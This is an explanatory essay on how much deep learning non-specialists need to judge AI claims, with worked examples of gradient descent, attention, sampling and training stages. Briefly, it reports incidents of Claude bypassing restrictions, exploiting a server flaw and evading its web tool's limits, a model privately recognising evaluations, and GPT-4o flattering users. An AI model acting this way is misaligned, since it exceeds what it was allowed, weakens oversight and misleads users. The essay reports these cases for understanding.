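# How much deep learning a non-specialist needs in order to judge claims about AI

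## What does it take to judge a claim about AI?

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's best-known AI systems, including chatbots, image generators and agents that write software. It uses neural networks, which are computer programs made of many simple units arranged in layers. The units pass numbers to one another along connections of differing strength. These strengths, along with some other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters. In deep learning, a computer sets the parameters of a many-layered network by running through a huge number of examples and correcting the network's errors, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Its developer has usually trained it further to answer questions or carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude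 and Gemini all run on large language models.

Most people who make decisions about AI are non-specialists, including nearly all reporters, legislators, judges, grant-makers and voters. They have to judge claims about AI but, unlike practitioners (engineers and researchers), they do not build or train it. Few people doubt that non-specialists should learn some of the vocabulary, but people disagree about whether they can gain a useful conceptual background without learning to build or train AI themselves. Such a background means knowing the vocabulary and roughly how the systems work, well enough to follow a technical claim and question it.

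### Four kinds of claim

How much background someone needs depends on the claim. Some claims are about what a system did in a test, while others are about how it works inside, how safe it is, or what will happen next. A person who is good at judging one kind of claim can be bad at judging another.

Test results are a kind of capability claim, a statement about what an AI system can do or will soon be able to do. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from many developers, gives independent scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. One score is a "hallucination rate" of 59%. This rate measures how often the model guesses when it does not know the correct answer, not the share of its answers that are false, so the questions it gets right are left out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets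 60 of 100 questions right. A 59% rate applies to the other 40, which makes about 24 false answers. A weaker model that gets only 20 right and guesses on 40% of the rest has a better rate but gives 32 false answers.

The same release, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, could mislead readers in a second way. It promises better coding from both Astra and its cheaper sibling Sol, but Artificial Analysis found Astra level with its predecessor and Sol three points down on its own coding index. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis could both be right, because OpenAI's page also mentions cleaner code style and fewer output tokens, and a model could improve on both without solving more problems. To judge the claim, a reader has to know what the tester measured, on which tasks and out of what total. That takes hardly any knowledge of neural networks, and a reporter who is used to crime statistics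 already has most of the skills needed.

Claims about the inside of a model are harder to judge without some technical knowledge. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 "believed, but did not say" that it was undergoing an evaluation. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their evidence comes from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes partway through processing a text. Their method trains one copy of the model to turn such a list into a passage of English, and another copy to turn the passage back into numbers. The training rewards the pair when the numbers that come out resemble the numbers that went in. The researchers point out that nothing in the training directly rewards a passage for being a true description,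 so they checked their cases with other methods. "Believed" is shorthand for all this, and it may be fair, but a reader who doesn't know what an activation is can't tell whether the word rests on a measurement or is just a manner of speaking.

There will probably be more claims of this sort. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers worry about catching fewer problems by reading what a model writes, because it now does more of its thinking without writing it down. Lindsey adds that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks' mechanisms but has moved towards work that is more immediately useful for safety. Researchers do not yet fully understand these mechanisms, so a company that implies it does should expect hard questions.

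A safety claim is a statement about whether an AI system will behave as intended, or about the harm it could cause. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of things Claude did that it should not have: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. The company concludes that the cases "identified to date" had "minimal real-world impact". Knowing something about how models work helps a reader judge this claim, for instance by showing why a model might treat a block as another obstacle to finishing its task. But the judgement depends mostly on how hard the company looked and who decided what counts as minimal. Anthropic withheld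 the names of the organisations at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, which is reasonable but means that an ordinary reader cannot check the claim. It did notify the government agencies involved and brief the White House, so some people outside the company have at least heard the details.

Other claims are about future progress in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, forecasts continued progress through 2030 but includes four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to acceleration. It cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. If that continued for five more years, complexity would grow about 380-fold. A person could understand every layer of a neural network and still not know whether the trend will continue.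 Judging that requires knowledge of money, chips, data and the record of earlier forecasts, and even experts with this knowledge can be wrong. The report, which used evidence from before December 2025, listed mathematics that requires novel insight among the tasks that most experts agreed AI could not perform. AI systems had done such mathematics before the end of 2026.

### Three levels of knowledge

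When a company writes, "We fine-tuned the model on 10,000 examples," how much a reader learns from this depends on what the reader already knows.

A reader who has learned the vocabulary knows that fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data. This reader won't suppose that the company built a model from scratch, and can ask which model it started from, who wrote the examples and what they were examples of. But the reader still can't tell whether ten thousand examples is a lot or hardly any.

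Someone with mechanistic intuition can use the number. Mechanistic intuition is a rough picture of how a process works that lets one predict what happens when part of it changes. Here, the picture is that a large language model gets most of its breadth from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses billions or trillions of examples according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. So 10,000 examples is at most about one new example for every 100,000 old ones, though the comparison is crude because examples vary in size. So small an addition is more likely to have brought out or redirected something the model could already do than to have taught it medicine. Small additions can still matter, though. The same report mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by stronger ones.

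This reader therefore asks what the model could do before the fine-tuning. They also ask whether the company tested it on questions much like the 10,000 examples, because a good score on those may not carry over to anything else. They ask whether another model wrote the examples, because the fine-tuned model may have picked up that model's mistakes. Finally, they ask whether the fine-tuning unintentionally changed anything, such as which requests the model refuses. All of these questions come from imagining the process with one part changed, which doesn't require writing code.

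A practitioner would want to know how big a correction the training made at each step, how many times it went through the examples, whether it changed all the parameters or only a small added set, and how the model did along the way on examples held back from training. They would also know which answers are normal. More importantly, they could rerun the training and check the result. A reader with good intuition may ask whether the refusals survived, but someone has to get access to the model and test it to find out.

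Educators divide the levels of knowledge differently. *From Understanding to Creation* (Shehu, 2026) reports a scheme by the education researcher Chiu that separates AI literacy (understanding AI), competency (applying it at work) and fluency (creating with it), and notes that most courses for students outside computer science stay at the first level. The scheme is a reasonable way to describe courses, but it puts readers who can define fine-tuning at the same level as those who can predict what it will do, and that difference matters most for judging claims.

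### Is there anything between ignorance and programming?

Some programmers say that no introduction to AI without code or mathematics is worth having, and that people should learn Python, linear algebra and a little calculus because those are the substance of the subject. This view has some merit, because people who have never programmed can lack notions so basic that an expert would never think to explain them. They may follow a good visual explanation from start to finish and still imagine a sort of person inside the machine, and they won't notice the mistake because they have no way to test their picture.

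Doctors, hospital managers and politicians will make decisions about AI without learning linear algebra. People often say this in reply to the programmers, but it is a reason to hope the programmers are wrong, not evidence that they are. A better reply is to look at what people can do without code, such as ask the questions about the 10,000 examples. A hospital manager who has learned only a list of things that chatbots do badly can't use it to judge a vendor's claim that the latest update has fixed them all. A manager who knows something about why the faults occur can at least ask whether a particular fault came from a design choice, which a developer might well reverse, or from a problem that nobody has solved.

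There is also some evidence from teaching that students don't need to start out as programmers. Shehu runs a one-semester course at George Mason University that has no prerequisites and takes up to 40 undergraduates, most of them from outside science and engineering. The students first treat the model as a black box, then study simple neural networks, image networks and finally large language models. Halfway through, they run a team experiment on chatbots, from which they are supposed to learn that a fluent explanation need not contain valid reasoning. By the end, on Shehu's account, they design and defend working AI tools. This evidence rests on the instructor's own classification of the students' work, so it deserves some caution.

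Shehu's students built and probed things, so their example doesn't show that reading is enough. Shehu suspects that people who only learn *about* AI will struggle to tell fluent output from sound reasoning. Sociologists of science would point to interactional expertise, which is fluency in a specialism gained by talking with its members rather than by practising it. The extreme belief therefore looks wrong insofar as there is plainly a middle ground. It is harder to say how far into that middle ground a person can get without building or probing anything.

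### AI literacy, and the part of it that concerns claims

What the public ought to know about AI is usually called AI literacy. *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) gives the most widely cited definition, based on a review of 150 documents about what experts think people should know and what people get wrong. It defines AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people "critically evaluate AI technologies", communicate and collaborate with AI, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. Only the first of these concerns judging claims. The rest concern use, and someone can use a chatbot very well without being able to judge a press release about one. Long and Magerko don't require programming, because they argue that most people who deal with AI in daily life won't need it and that it can be a major barrier to getting started.

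They break the definition down into 17 competencies. Several are plainly useful for judging claims, such as knowing what AI does well and badly, knowing the steps of machine learning, and understanding that data need interpretation. Recognising the sensors on a device is less so. None is squarely about the position most non-specialists are in, which is that they have a claim in front of them and not the technology. (Some of the details have aged too. In 2020 it was reasonable to write that humans remained better at most tasks involving creativity or the transfer of knowledge.)

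AI literacy also has no universally accepted definition, as *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (2026) notes. That paper treats critical evaluation as an advanced skill built on top of literacy, which would put judging claims outside the term. New frameworks keep appearing, including one from the OECD and the European Commission in 2026, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that they describe what people should be able to do and do not by themselves measure it. Whether more AI literacy improves judgement is a separate, empirical question.

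In *AI Literacy*, Lund and Teel (2026) make a sharper complaint about four frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. They conclude that all four train people to be careful consumers of AI output and neglect their part in governing the systems. Four is a small sample, and they concede that the frameworks' own language is sometimes more ambitious. But one of their points seems right, and it also counts against the programmers: a highly technical user can still be a mere consumer, and someone with modest skills goes beyond consuming by asking why a system frames a question as it does.

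### Who needs a conceptual background

Reporters meet every kind of claim, most often test results, and usually on a deadline. They need broad knowledge and the habit of looking for a second measurement. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a decent example from the French trade press. It compared OpenAI's praise for an earlier model with tests by two outside firms and reported no major advance overall, but fewer hallucinations and strong programming, at a price 83% higher.

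Legislators who have to act on safety claims and forecasts face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma": rules that come too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Long and Magerko warn that misconceptions about AI can misdirect regulation. For example, a legislator who thinks that AI improves only through bigger initial training runs might write a law that counts only those runs. But the report found that by early 2026, gains were coming increasingly from later training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Mechanistic intuition helps legislators write laws that fit how AI actually improves.

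A judge considers one system and a past event, and may have to decide, for example, whether the developer could have foreseen what the model did. Two paid experts will probably disagree about that. Unlike a reporter, a judge can make people answer questions, and has more time to listen, but works mostly with the evidence that the parties bring. So a judge can manage with less breadth, but needs to understand one mechanism well enough to notice when an expert has dodged the question.

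Grant-makers may need to know the most about deep learning, since they fund experiments that nobody has run yet. If an applicant proposes to read a model's beliefs from its activations, the grant-maker has to work out what the results would look like if the method did not work, which is hard for someone who knows only the vocabulary.

Voters have the least time and no expert to ask. They seldom have to settle a technical claim themselves, but they do choose between candidates who make such claims. It helps if they can recognise what kind of claim a candidate is making and what would count as evidence for it. For example, a candidate might offer a test score as proof that a system is safe, when the score only measures how well the system did on that test.

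## How does a neural network learn from data?

A computer sets a network's parameters by starting with random values and repeating a short cycle. It makes a prediction, measures how wrong the prediction is, works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, and moves them all a little. A large network needs a great many repetitions, but anyone can work through the cycle with a pencil if the model has only one parameter.

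### One parameter, by hand

The model y = wx multiplies an input x by its only parameter, w, to predict y. Suppose the training data consist of a single example, in which x is 2 and y is 6. The right value of w is plainly 3, but the computer has to find it, starting from a guess of w = 1.

With that guess the model predicts 2, which is 4 too low. Training tries to reduce the loss, a number calculated from this error. A common choice is to square the error, which here gives a loss of 16. Squaring makes every error positive and makes one big miss count more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

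The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. If w were 1.01, the model would predict 2.02 and the loss would be 3.98², or about 15.84. Increasing w by 0.01 therefore lowers the loss by about 0.16, which gives an estimated gradient of roughly −16 per unit of w. Calculus gives the exact figure: 2x(wx − y) = 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. Because the gradient is negative, the loss falls as w rises, so w should go up.

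To update w, the computer multiplies the gradient by a small number, the step size (usually called the learning rate), and subtracts the result from w. With a step size of 0.1, the new w is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6. The model now predicts 5.2 and the loss is 0.64. This procedure is called gradient descent. Even if the step size stays the same, the changes to w get smaller because the gradient shrinks along with the error.

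With a step size of 0.3, w jumps to 5.8. It moves in the right direction but overshoots 3 by more than the original guess fell short, so the loss rises to 31.36. The next step overshoots even further in the other direction.

| Updates so far | w, step size 0.1 | Loss | w, step size 0.3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.64 | 5.8 | 31.36 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 0.03 | −0.92 | 61.47 |
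| 3 | 2.984 | 0.001 | 8.488 | 120.47 |

When the swings grow, as on the right of the table, practitioners say that training diverges. Whether this happens depends on the step size and on the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the gradient changes as w changes. Here the gradient goes from −16 at w = 1 to 0 at w = 3, so the curvature is 8. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that, for a loss of this shape, the swings grow once the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the step size. For a curvature of 8, the limit is a step size of 0.25, at which w would alternate between 1 and 5 forever.

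According to the same review, if every step uses all the training data, the curvature of a typical real network rises to that limit and then stays near it, because the swings push the parameters towards flatter regions. Someone who knew only the pencil example would wrongly expect training to fail at that point.

### From one parameter to billions

Cotra, in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, describes a network with ten parameters that takes in three numbers. The first layer adds them up twice, giving each number a different weight each time, which uses six parameters. It then replaces any negative sum with zero. The second layer does the same to the two results, using the other four parameters, and outputs two numbers. Bigger networks have more layers and more sums in each, and by 2021 the largest had hundreds of billions of parameters. An image goes in as a list of colour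 values. Text goes in as a list with a place for every possible token.

Layers add nothing to a network without a non-linear step between them, such as the function that zeroes out negative numbers. Multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6, and any stack of plain weighted sums likewise collapses into a single layer, which can only represent straight-line relationships. With the non-linear step, a large enough network can represent practically any relationship between inputs and outputs. The theorem that establishes this shows only that suitable parameters exist. As Cotra points out, training might have no realistic chance of finding them, so the theorem is no evidence that a particular network can learn a particular task.

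Finding the gradient by trial would be hopeless at this scale, since a billion parameters would need a billion little trials for every update. Backpropagation gets all the gradients from one pass backwards through the network. Suppose that an input of 2 goes through a parameter w₁ = 1, which gives 2, and then through w₂ = 2, which gives a prediction of 4 when the right answer is 6. The computer starts at the end:

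- The loss changes by 2 × (4 − 6) = −4 for each unit of the prediction.
- w₂ multiplied a 2 to make that prediction, so its gradient is −4 × 2 = −8.
- The loss also changes by −4 × 2 = −8 for each unit of the middle value, because w₂ doubles whatever comes in.
- w₁ multiplied an input of 2 to make the middle value, so its gradient is −8 × 2 = −16.

The computer worked out the −4 once and used it for both parameters. In a large network, a vast number of parameters in the earlier layers share each such result, so reusing it saves computation. Backpropagation keeps track of how much each parameter contributed to the error. The computer usually does this for a small random batch of examples at a time, so each update follows only a rough estimate of the best direction.

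Cotra thinks that training resembles natural selection more than human learning, and mostly writes "search" and "select" instead of "learn" and "teach". This habit is useful for anyone who tends to imagine the network as a pupil, because training keeps whatever lowers the loss, whether or not a person would say that the network had understood.

### What a non-specialist can skip

A non-specialist can skip the rules of calculus, matrix notation, the exact choice of non-linear function, the batch size, and refinements of gradient descent such as Adam and Muon. Claims about AI seldom depend on these details. Changes to some of them can also offset each other. For example, doubling both the step size and the batch size while halving the number of steps often leaves the course of training nearly unchanged.

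Even experts can predict less from these details than one might expect. Simon and colleagues write that people discovered today's training methods largely by trial and error, and they list why Adam and Muon beat plain gradient descent on language models as an open problem. They also describe a long debate over which of two network designs was better for computer vision. The designs turned out to perform similarly once researchers matched the computing power, the data and the training recipe. So a reader doesn't learn very much from hearing that a product has a novel architecture, and would do better to ask about the data.

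The loss and the data are the parts that nobody should skip, because they set the direction of every update.

### Fitting old cases and predicting new ones

A model with zero loss on its training data may still fail to generalise, which means doing well on cases that were not in that data. The rule y = 3x fits the example above perfectly, but so do y = x + 4 and y = x² + 2. For x = 10, the three rules predict 30, 14 and 102. Since all three fit the data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one the model learns, and whether the model generalises depends on what that is.

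*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of predicting from colour and softness whether a mango is good. A model that calls every mango good is too crude and will do badly even on the mangoes it has seen, which is underfitting. A model that calls a mango good only if its colour and softness almost exactly match those of a good mango in the sample will get all the good mangoes in the sample right, but reject almost every new good one. This is overfitting, where the model has learned the accidents of the sample along with the pattern, or instead of it.

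To find out which has happened, developers hold back some of the data, train the model on the rest and then test it on the part they held back. The score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on new cases if the test cases were not in the training data (when they were, the test is contaminated) and the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this second assumption crucial to the standard theory. If the market switches to a different variety of mango, the old test score may no longer be a reliable estimate. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* warns that a system can do well on held-out data by relying on a superficial feature, and then fail when used on slightly different data.

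### Why large networks don't simply memorise

Statisticians long expected large networks to overfit. They reasoned that as a model gets more parameters, its error on new cases should first fall, because it can capture more of the pattern, and then rise, because it starts to capture the noise. A network with far more parameters than examples should therefore be well past the point where error starts to rise.

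In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that this account was incomplete. They trained a network with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. It got 100% of the training pictures right and 86% of the test pictures. Then they trained the same network in the same way with random labels on the training pictures. It again matched 100% of the training labels, which it could only do by memorising them, but it got just 10% of the test pictures right, the same as guessing. A network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, fitted 95% of about a million random labels.

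The network was able to memorise, but with real labels it did far more than that. Only the labels differed, so the network's size and the training method can't fully explain this, and part of the explanation must lie in the data.

Later work found that as researchers enlarge a network, its test error often falls, rises to a peak at about the size where the network can only just fit all its training data, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier low. This pattern is called double descent. Roughly speaking, a network at the peak has just enough freedom to fit every example, including the wrongly labelled ones, and can do so only by learning an irregular function. A larger network can fit the same examples in many ways, some of them much smoother.

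In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) consider such explanations intuitive but hard to test. They found the peak on CIFAR-10 after replacing a fifth of the labels with random ones. It largely disappeared when they averaged the predictions of eight runs of a different training method, which adds random noise to each update. With entirely random labels, single networks near the peak had an average loss of 8.66. The averaged predictions had a loss of 2.30, about what a model gets by giving all ten classes an equal chance. Much of the peak therefore seems to come from individual networks making wrong predictions with high confidence.

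Double descent rarely matters to users of AI, despite the attention it gets. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that it generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models, perhaps because developers routinely use techniques that discourage overfitting. Another likely reason is that language models are trained on so much data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text memorised it until they reached this capacity, then began to learn general patterns instead.

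At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, though this is an extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues measured models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They mention an 8-billion-parameter model whose training text took up around 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much, so it can't have memorised most of that text. But 3.6 gigabytes is enough for a few thousand books, so a judge in a copyright case couldn't use this arithmetic to rule out that the model had memorised a particular one.

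### The preference for simple functions

The usual explanation for good generalisation is that, among all the functions that fit the data, training tends to find a simple one. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this is neither strange nor special to neural networks. Suppose a formula has terms in x, x², x³ and so on up to a very high power, and the loss includes a penalty that is heavier for higher powers. If the data lie on a line, training will produce a line, because using the high powers would increase the penalty. If the data are pure noise, training will use the high powers to fit the noise. In Wilson's tests on three problems, a penalised formula with powers up to x¹⁵ did at least as well as a quadratic and an unpenalised formula of the same length, however much data there was.

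Developers don't usually write such a penalty into a neural network, so the preference has to come from somewhere else. Gradient descent may be one source. Zhang and colleagues note that in simple linear models it finds the solution with the smallest parameters. But it can't be the only source. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers guessed parameters at random until they found networks with a low loss, and these networks also generalised competitively.

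Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, have proved a result along these lines. They consider choosing at random among all the settings of a large network that fit the data. If a much smaller network could explain the data, then with enough examples the random choice will probably generalise well. This is because a small network can sit inside a large one in an enormous number of ways, so the settings that generalise well far outnumber those that generalise badly. Using a different approach, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, reach the compatible conclusion that networks generalise because they have a built-in bias towards simple functions and because real data have structure.

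Sterkenburg and colleagues think this leaves a gap. The older theory has theorems linking the simplicity of a whole class of models to good generalisation. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single model, which in any case depends on how one describes the model. Counting parameters is not a reliable measure of simplicity, because y = sin(ax) has only one parameter, yet the family of curves it produces is flexible enough to count as infinitely complex in the older theory. Anyone who says that networks work because they tend to learn simple functions is also assuming that the right answers are simple in the same sense, and this assumption needs its own defence.

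Wilson would reply that there are mathematical guarantees for any model that fits its data and compresses into a small file. That is true, but Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such a guarantee is not very useful unless the data allow a compressible fit, which is again an assumption about the data. Madhow and Wang's proof depends on the same condition. Wilson seems right that large networks break no law of statistics, and Sterkenburg and colleagues seem right that nobody has fully explained why the preference for simple solutions suits the world so well. That preference doesn't always suit the world, though. *A too-good-to-be-true prior* argues that a simple solution to a really hard problem is probably a shortcut.

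Researchers also don't yet know which notion of simplicity networks favour, or why larger networks seem to favour it more strongly. Endemann (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning*, quotes Simon Prince as saying that the title of his textbook, also called *Understanding Deep Learning*, is partly a joke because no one really understands it. As a result, people have to test a network to find out how well it will handle a new kind of case, because they can't work that out from its design.

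### Labels, raw data and rewards

Gradient descent needs a loss, and a loss needs something to compare the model's output with. There are three common sources for this.

In supervised learning, people label each example in the training data, for instance marking a picture "cat" or "truck". The loss measures how far the network's output is from the label. Labels are expensive, and training also pushes the network towards the labellers' mistakes.

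In self-supervised learning, the answers come from the data. The computer hides part of each example and trains the network to predict it. For a language model, the hidden part is the next token, so developers can train on trillions of tokens of existing text without needing people to label it. But the loss rewards likely continuations, whether or not they are true.

In reinforcement learning, the model gets a score for what it did rather than a right answer to copy. In Cotra's example of a board game, a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Training makes the moves that came before a win a little more likely and the moves that came before a loss a little less likely. Bad moves in a game the model won also become a little more likely, and it takes many games for these errors to average out.

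The score can come from human judges or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Cotra argues that the way a model is trained affects how far it can go. Pure imitation wouldn't produce kinds of insight that people couldn't have, although the model could work faster than they do. Training on human approval can take a model further, since it is easier to recognise a brilliant meal than to cook one. Scores based on real results could lead to strategies that no human would have thought of or even recognised as good. Human judges, however, will reward errors they miss. They are also slow, so developers may train a second model to predict their verdicts and do most of the scoring. The first model then learns to satisfy a prediction of what people would like. Large language models usually learn in more than one of these ways, in stages.

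### Questions to ask of a claim

Suppose a company tells a hospital manager that its network detects pneumonia on chest X-rays as reliably as a radiologist. The manager cannot inspect the network's parameters, but can ask some good questions.

What a neural network learns depends on what its training rewarded. A network trained to match radiologists' opinions learns to agree with radiologists, while one trained to match later laboratory results learns something closer to the disease.

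The X-rays used to test the network should come from patients who aren't in the training data. Holding back only some of a patient's images isn't enough.

Test examples that come from the same place as the training data don't show how well a network will work elsewhere. If all the images came from one hospital's machines, for example, the network has not been tested on the different images that another hospital's machines will produce.

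A network trained to detect disease in X-rays may score well without learning to recognise the disease. If the sickest patients were X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, for example, the network could do well by recognising the machine.

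## How is a large language model built, and what happens when it runs?

Every time a large language model runs, it gives each token in its vocabulary a score for how well that token would continue the text so far. Other software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 runs. A chatbot's other behavior, such as refusing a request or searching the web, depends on how its developer trained the model and on the software around it.

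### From a sentence to a list of scores

Suppose the text so far is "The river burst its banks, so the road was". A program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, usually one for a common word and several for a rare one. The model receives each token's number in the vocabulary rather than its spelling, which is one reason language models have been bad at counting letters.

Developers usually quote prices per million tokens, and someone who thinks of a token as a word can misread them. A company might charge 20% less per token than its rival, but if its tokenizer cuts the same document into 30% more tokens, the document costs 4% more to process.

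Next, the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a vector of 8,192 numbers for each. Training sets these numbers along with the other parameters. At this point the vector for "banks" is the same as it would be in a sentence about money.

The model tells the two apart through attention, a step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. From each token's vector, the model computes three more: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what information would be useful at this point in the text, the key represents what kind of information the token offers, and the value is the information itself. To work out how much "banks" should draw on "river", the model multiplies the query for "banks" by the key for "river", number by number, and adds up the results. It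 does the same with the keys for the other tokens up to and including "banks", then converts the totals into shares that add up to 1.

Suppose the shares are 0.7 for "river", 0.2 for "burst" and 0.1 for "banks" itself, leaving out the small words. Suppose one number in each value vector measures a connection with water, and is 1 for "river", 0.5 for "burst" and 0 for "banks". Then "banks" receives 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8, and its vector now includes some information about water. In a real model nobody assigns meanings to the numbers, and each layer makes many such comparisons in parallel.

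The parameters that produce the queries, keys and values are the same for every text, but the model computes new shares for each one. Practitioners call these shares attention weights. Confusingly, they also call the parameters weights, as in "open weights".

After attention, each token's vector passes through a small, ordinary network. These two steps make up a layer, and Llama 3 70B has 80 layers. By the last layer, the vector for "was" can reflect the flood, the road and the grammar of the sentence. Google researchers published this design, the transformer, in 2017, and most large language models still use some version of it.

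Knowing how attention works helps a reader judge the claim that a model can "read" a document of a million tokens. In the basic design, the model compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons, and developers use shortcuts to save computation. Even without shortcuts, attention is divided among all the tokens, so a crucial clause on page 300 of a contract may get little of it. The claim means that the whole contract fits in the model's input, but the model may still fail to use the clause.

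### From scores to words

The model uses the final vector for "was" to score every token in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only three candidates, "closed" with a score of 2, "flooded" with 1 and "wet" with 0. To turn the scores into probabilities, the computer raises e, a fixed number of about 2.718, to the power of each score. This gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

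The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, which makes the top-scoring token more likely to be picked.

| Next token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
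|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| flooded | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| wet | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

At a temperature of 1, two runs of this example would choose different tokens about half the time. Each chosen token becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one, so two answers to the same question can end up very different. A screenshot of a chatbot saying something outrageous shows that it can give that answer, but someone would have to ask the question many times to find out whether the answer is typical.

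Chen and Pu (2026), in *Using Games to Learn How Large Language Models Work*, propose teaching this to the public with a game in which a player and a computer take turns adding a word to a story. They want players to learn that language models "do not 'think ahead'" about what to write. The game illustrates sampling well, but it doesn't support that conclusion. A novelist at a typewriter produces one letter at a time and can still plan ahead. A model chooses one token at a time, but the vectors its layers compute before each choice can hold information that will only be useful several words later. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model plans ahead.

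### From predicting text to answering questions

Training usually begins with pretraining and continues with several kinds of post-training. Developers mix and repeat the later stages, so the order below is typical but can vary.

In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the parameters to make the next token in a huge collection of text more probable. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the river example, the loss is 0.41 if the text continues with "closed", 1.41 if with "flooded" and 2.41 if with "wet". Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the figure companies report is the average loss over all the tokens, which they often call log-perplexity.

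Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and much else that helps it predict text. A base model continues documents, so it does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might add "What is the capital of Spain?", because questions often come in lists.

Many people said in 2025 that pretraining had hit a wall. Assessing that claim requires knowing what pretraining is supposed to improve. OpenAI has since published the losses of 13 of its base models on a held-out sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analyse these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. So pretraining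 at OpenAI had not hit a wall, at least on this narrow measure. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that improvement on measures of what the models can do did not speed up as much, and that researchers do not agree on why.

The next stage is usually imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests and good answers, written by people or by other models, and trains the model to predict the answers. After this, the model responds to a question instead of adding another question, and it adopts the tone and layout of the examples. The examples also shape its statements about itself. A chatbot's claim that a certain company made it, or that it has no feelings, may repeat an example, so the claim is weak evidence about the chatbot.

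In preference training, people or AI models compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A reward model, trained to predict these choices, gives each answer a score. In a common version, the same formula as before turns the scores into probabilities, so an answer that scores 2 should beat one that scores 1 about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. When AI models do the comparing, they often follow written principles, so their choices depend heavily on who wrote those principles.

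Preference training affects politeness, length, caution and which requests the model refuses. It can also make a model flatter people, since people like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A model's agreement with a user is therefore weaker evidence that the user is right than it may seem.

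The newest of the main stages is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions and programs that must pass tests. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the two correct attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely. If all eight attempts fail, they all score the same, so training has no basis for making any of them more or less likely. This is partly why the method needs a good base model.

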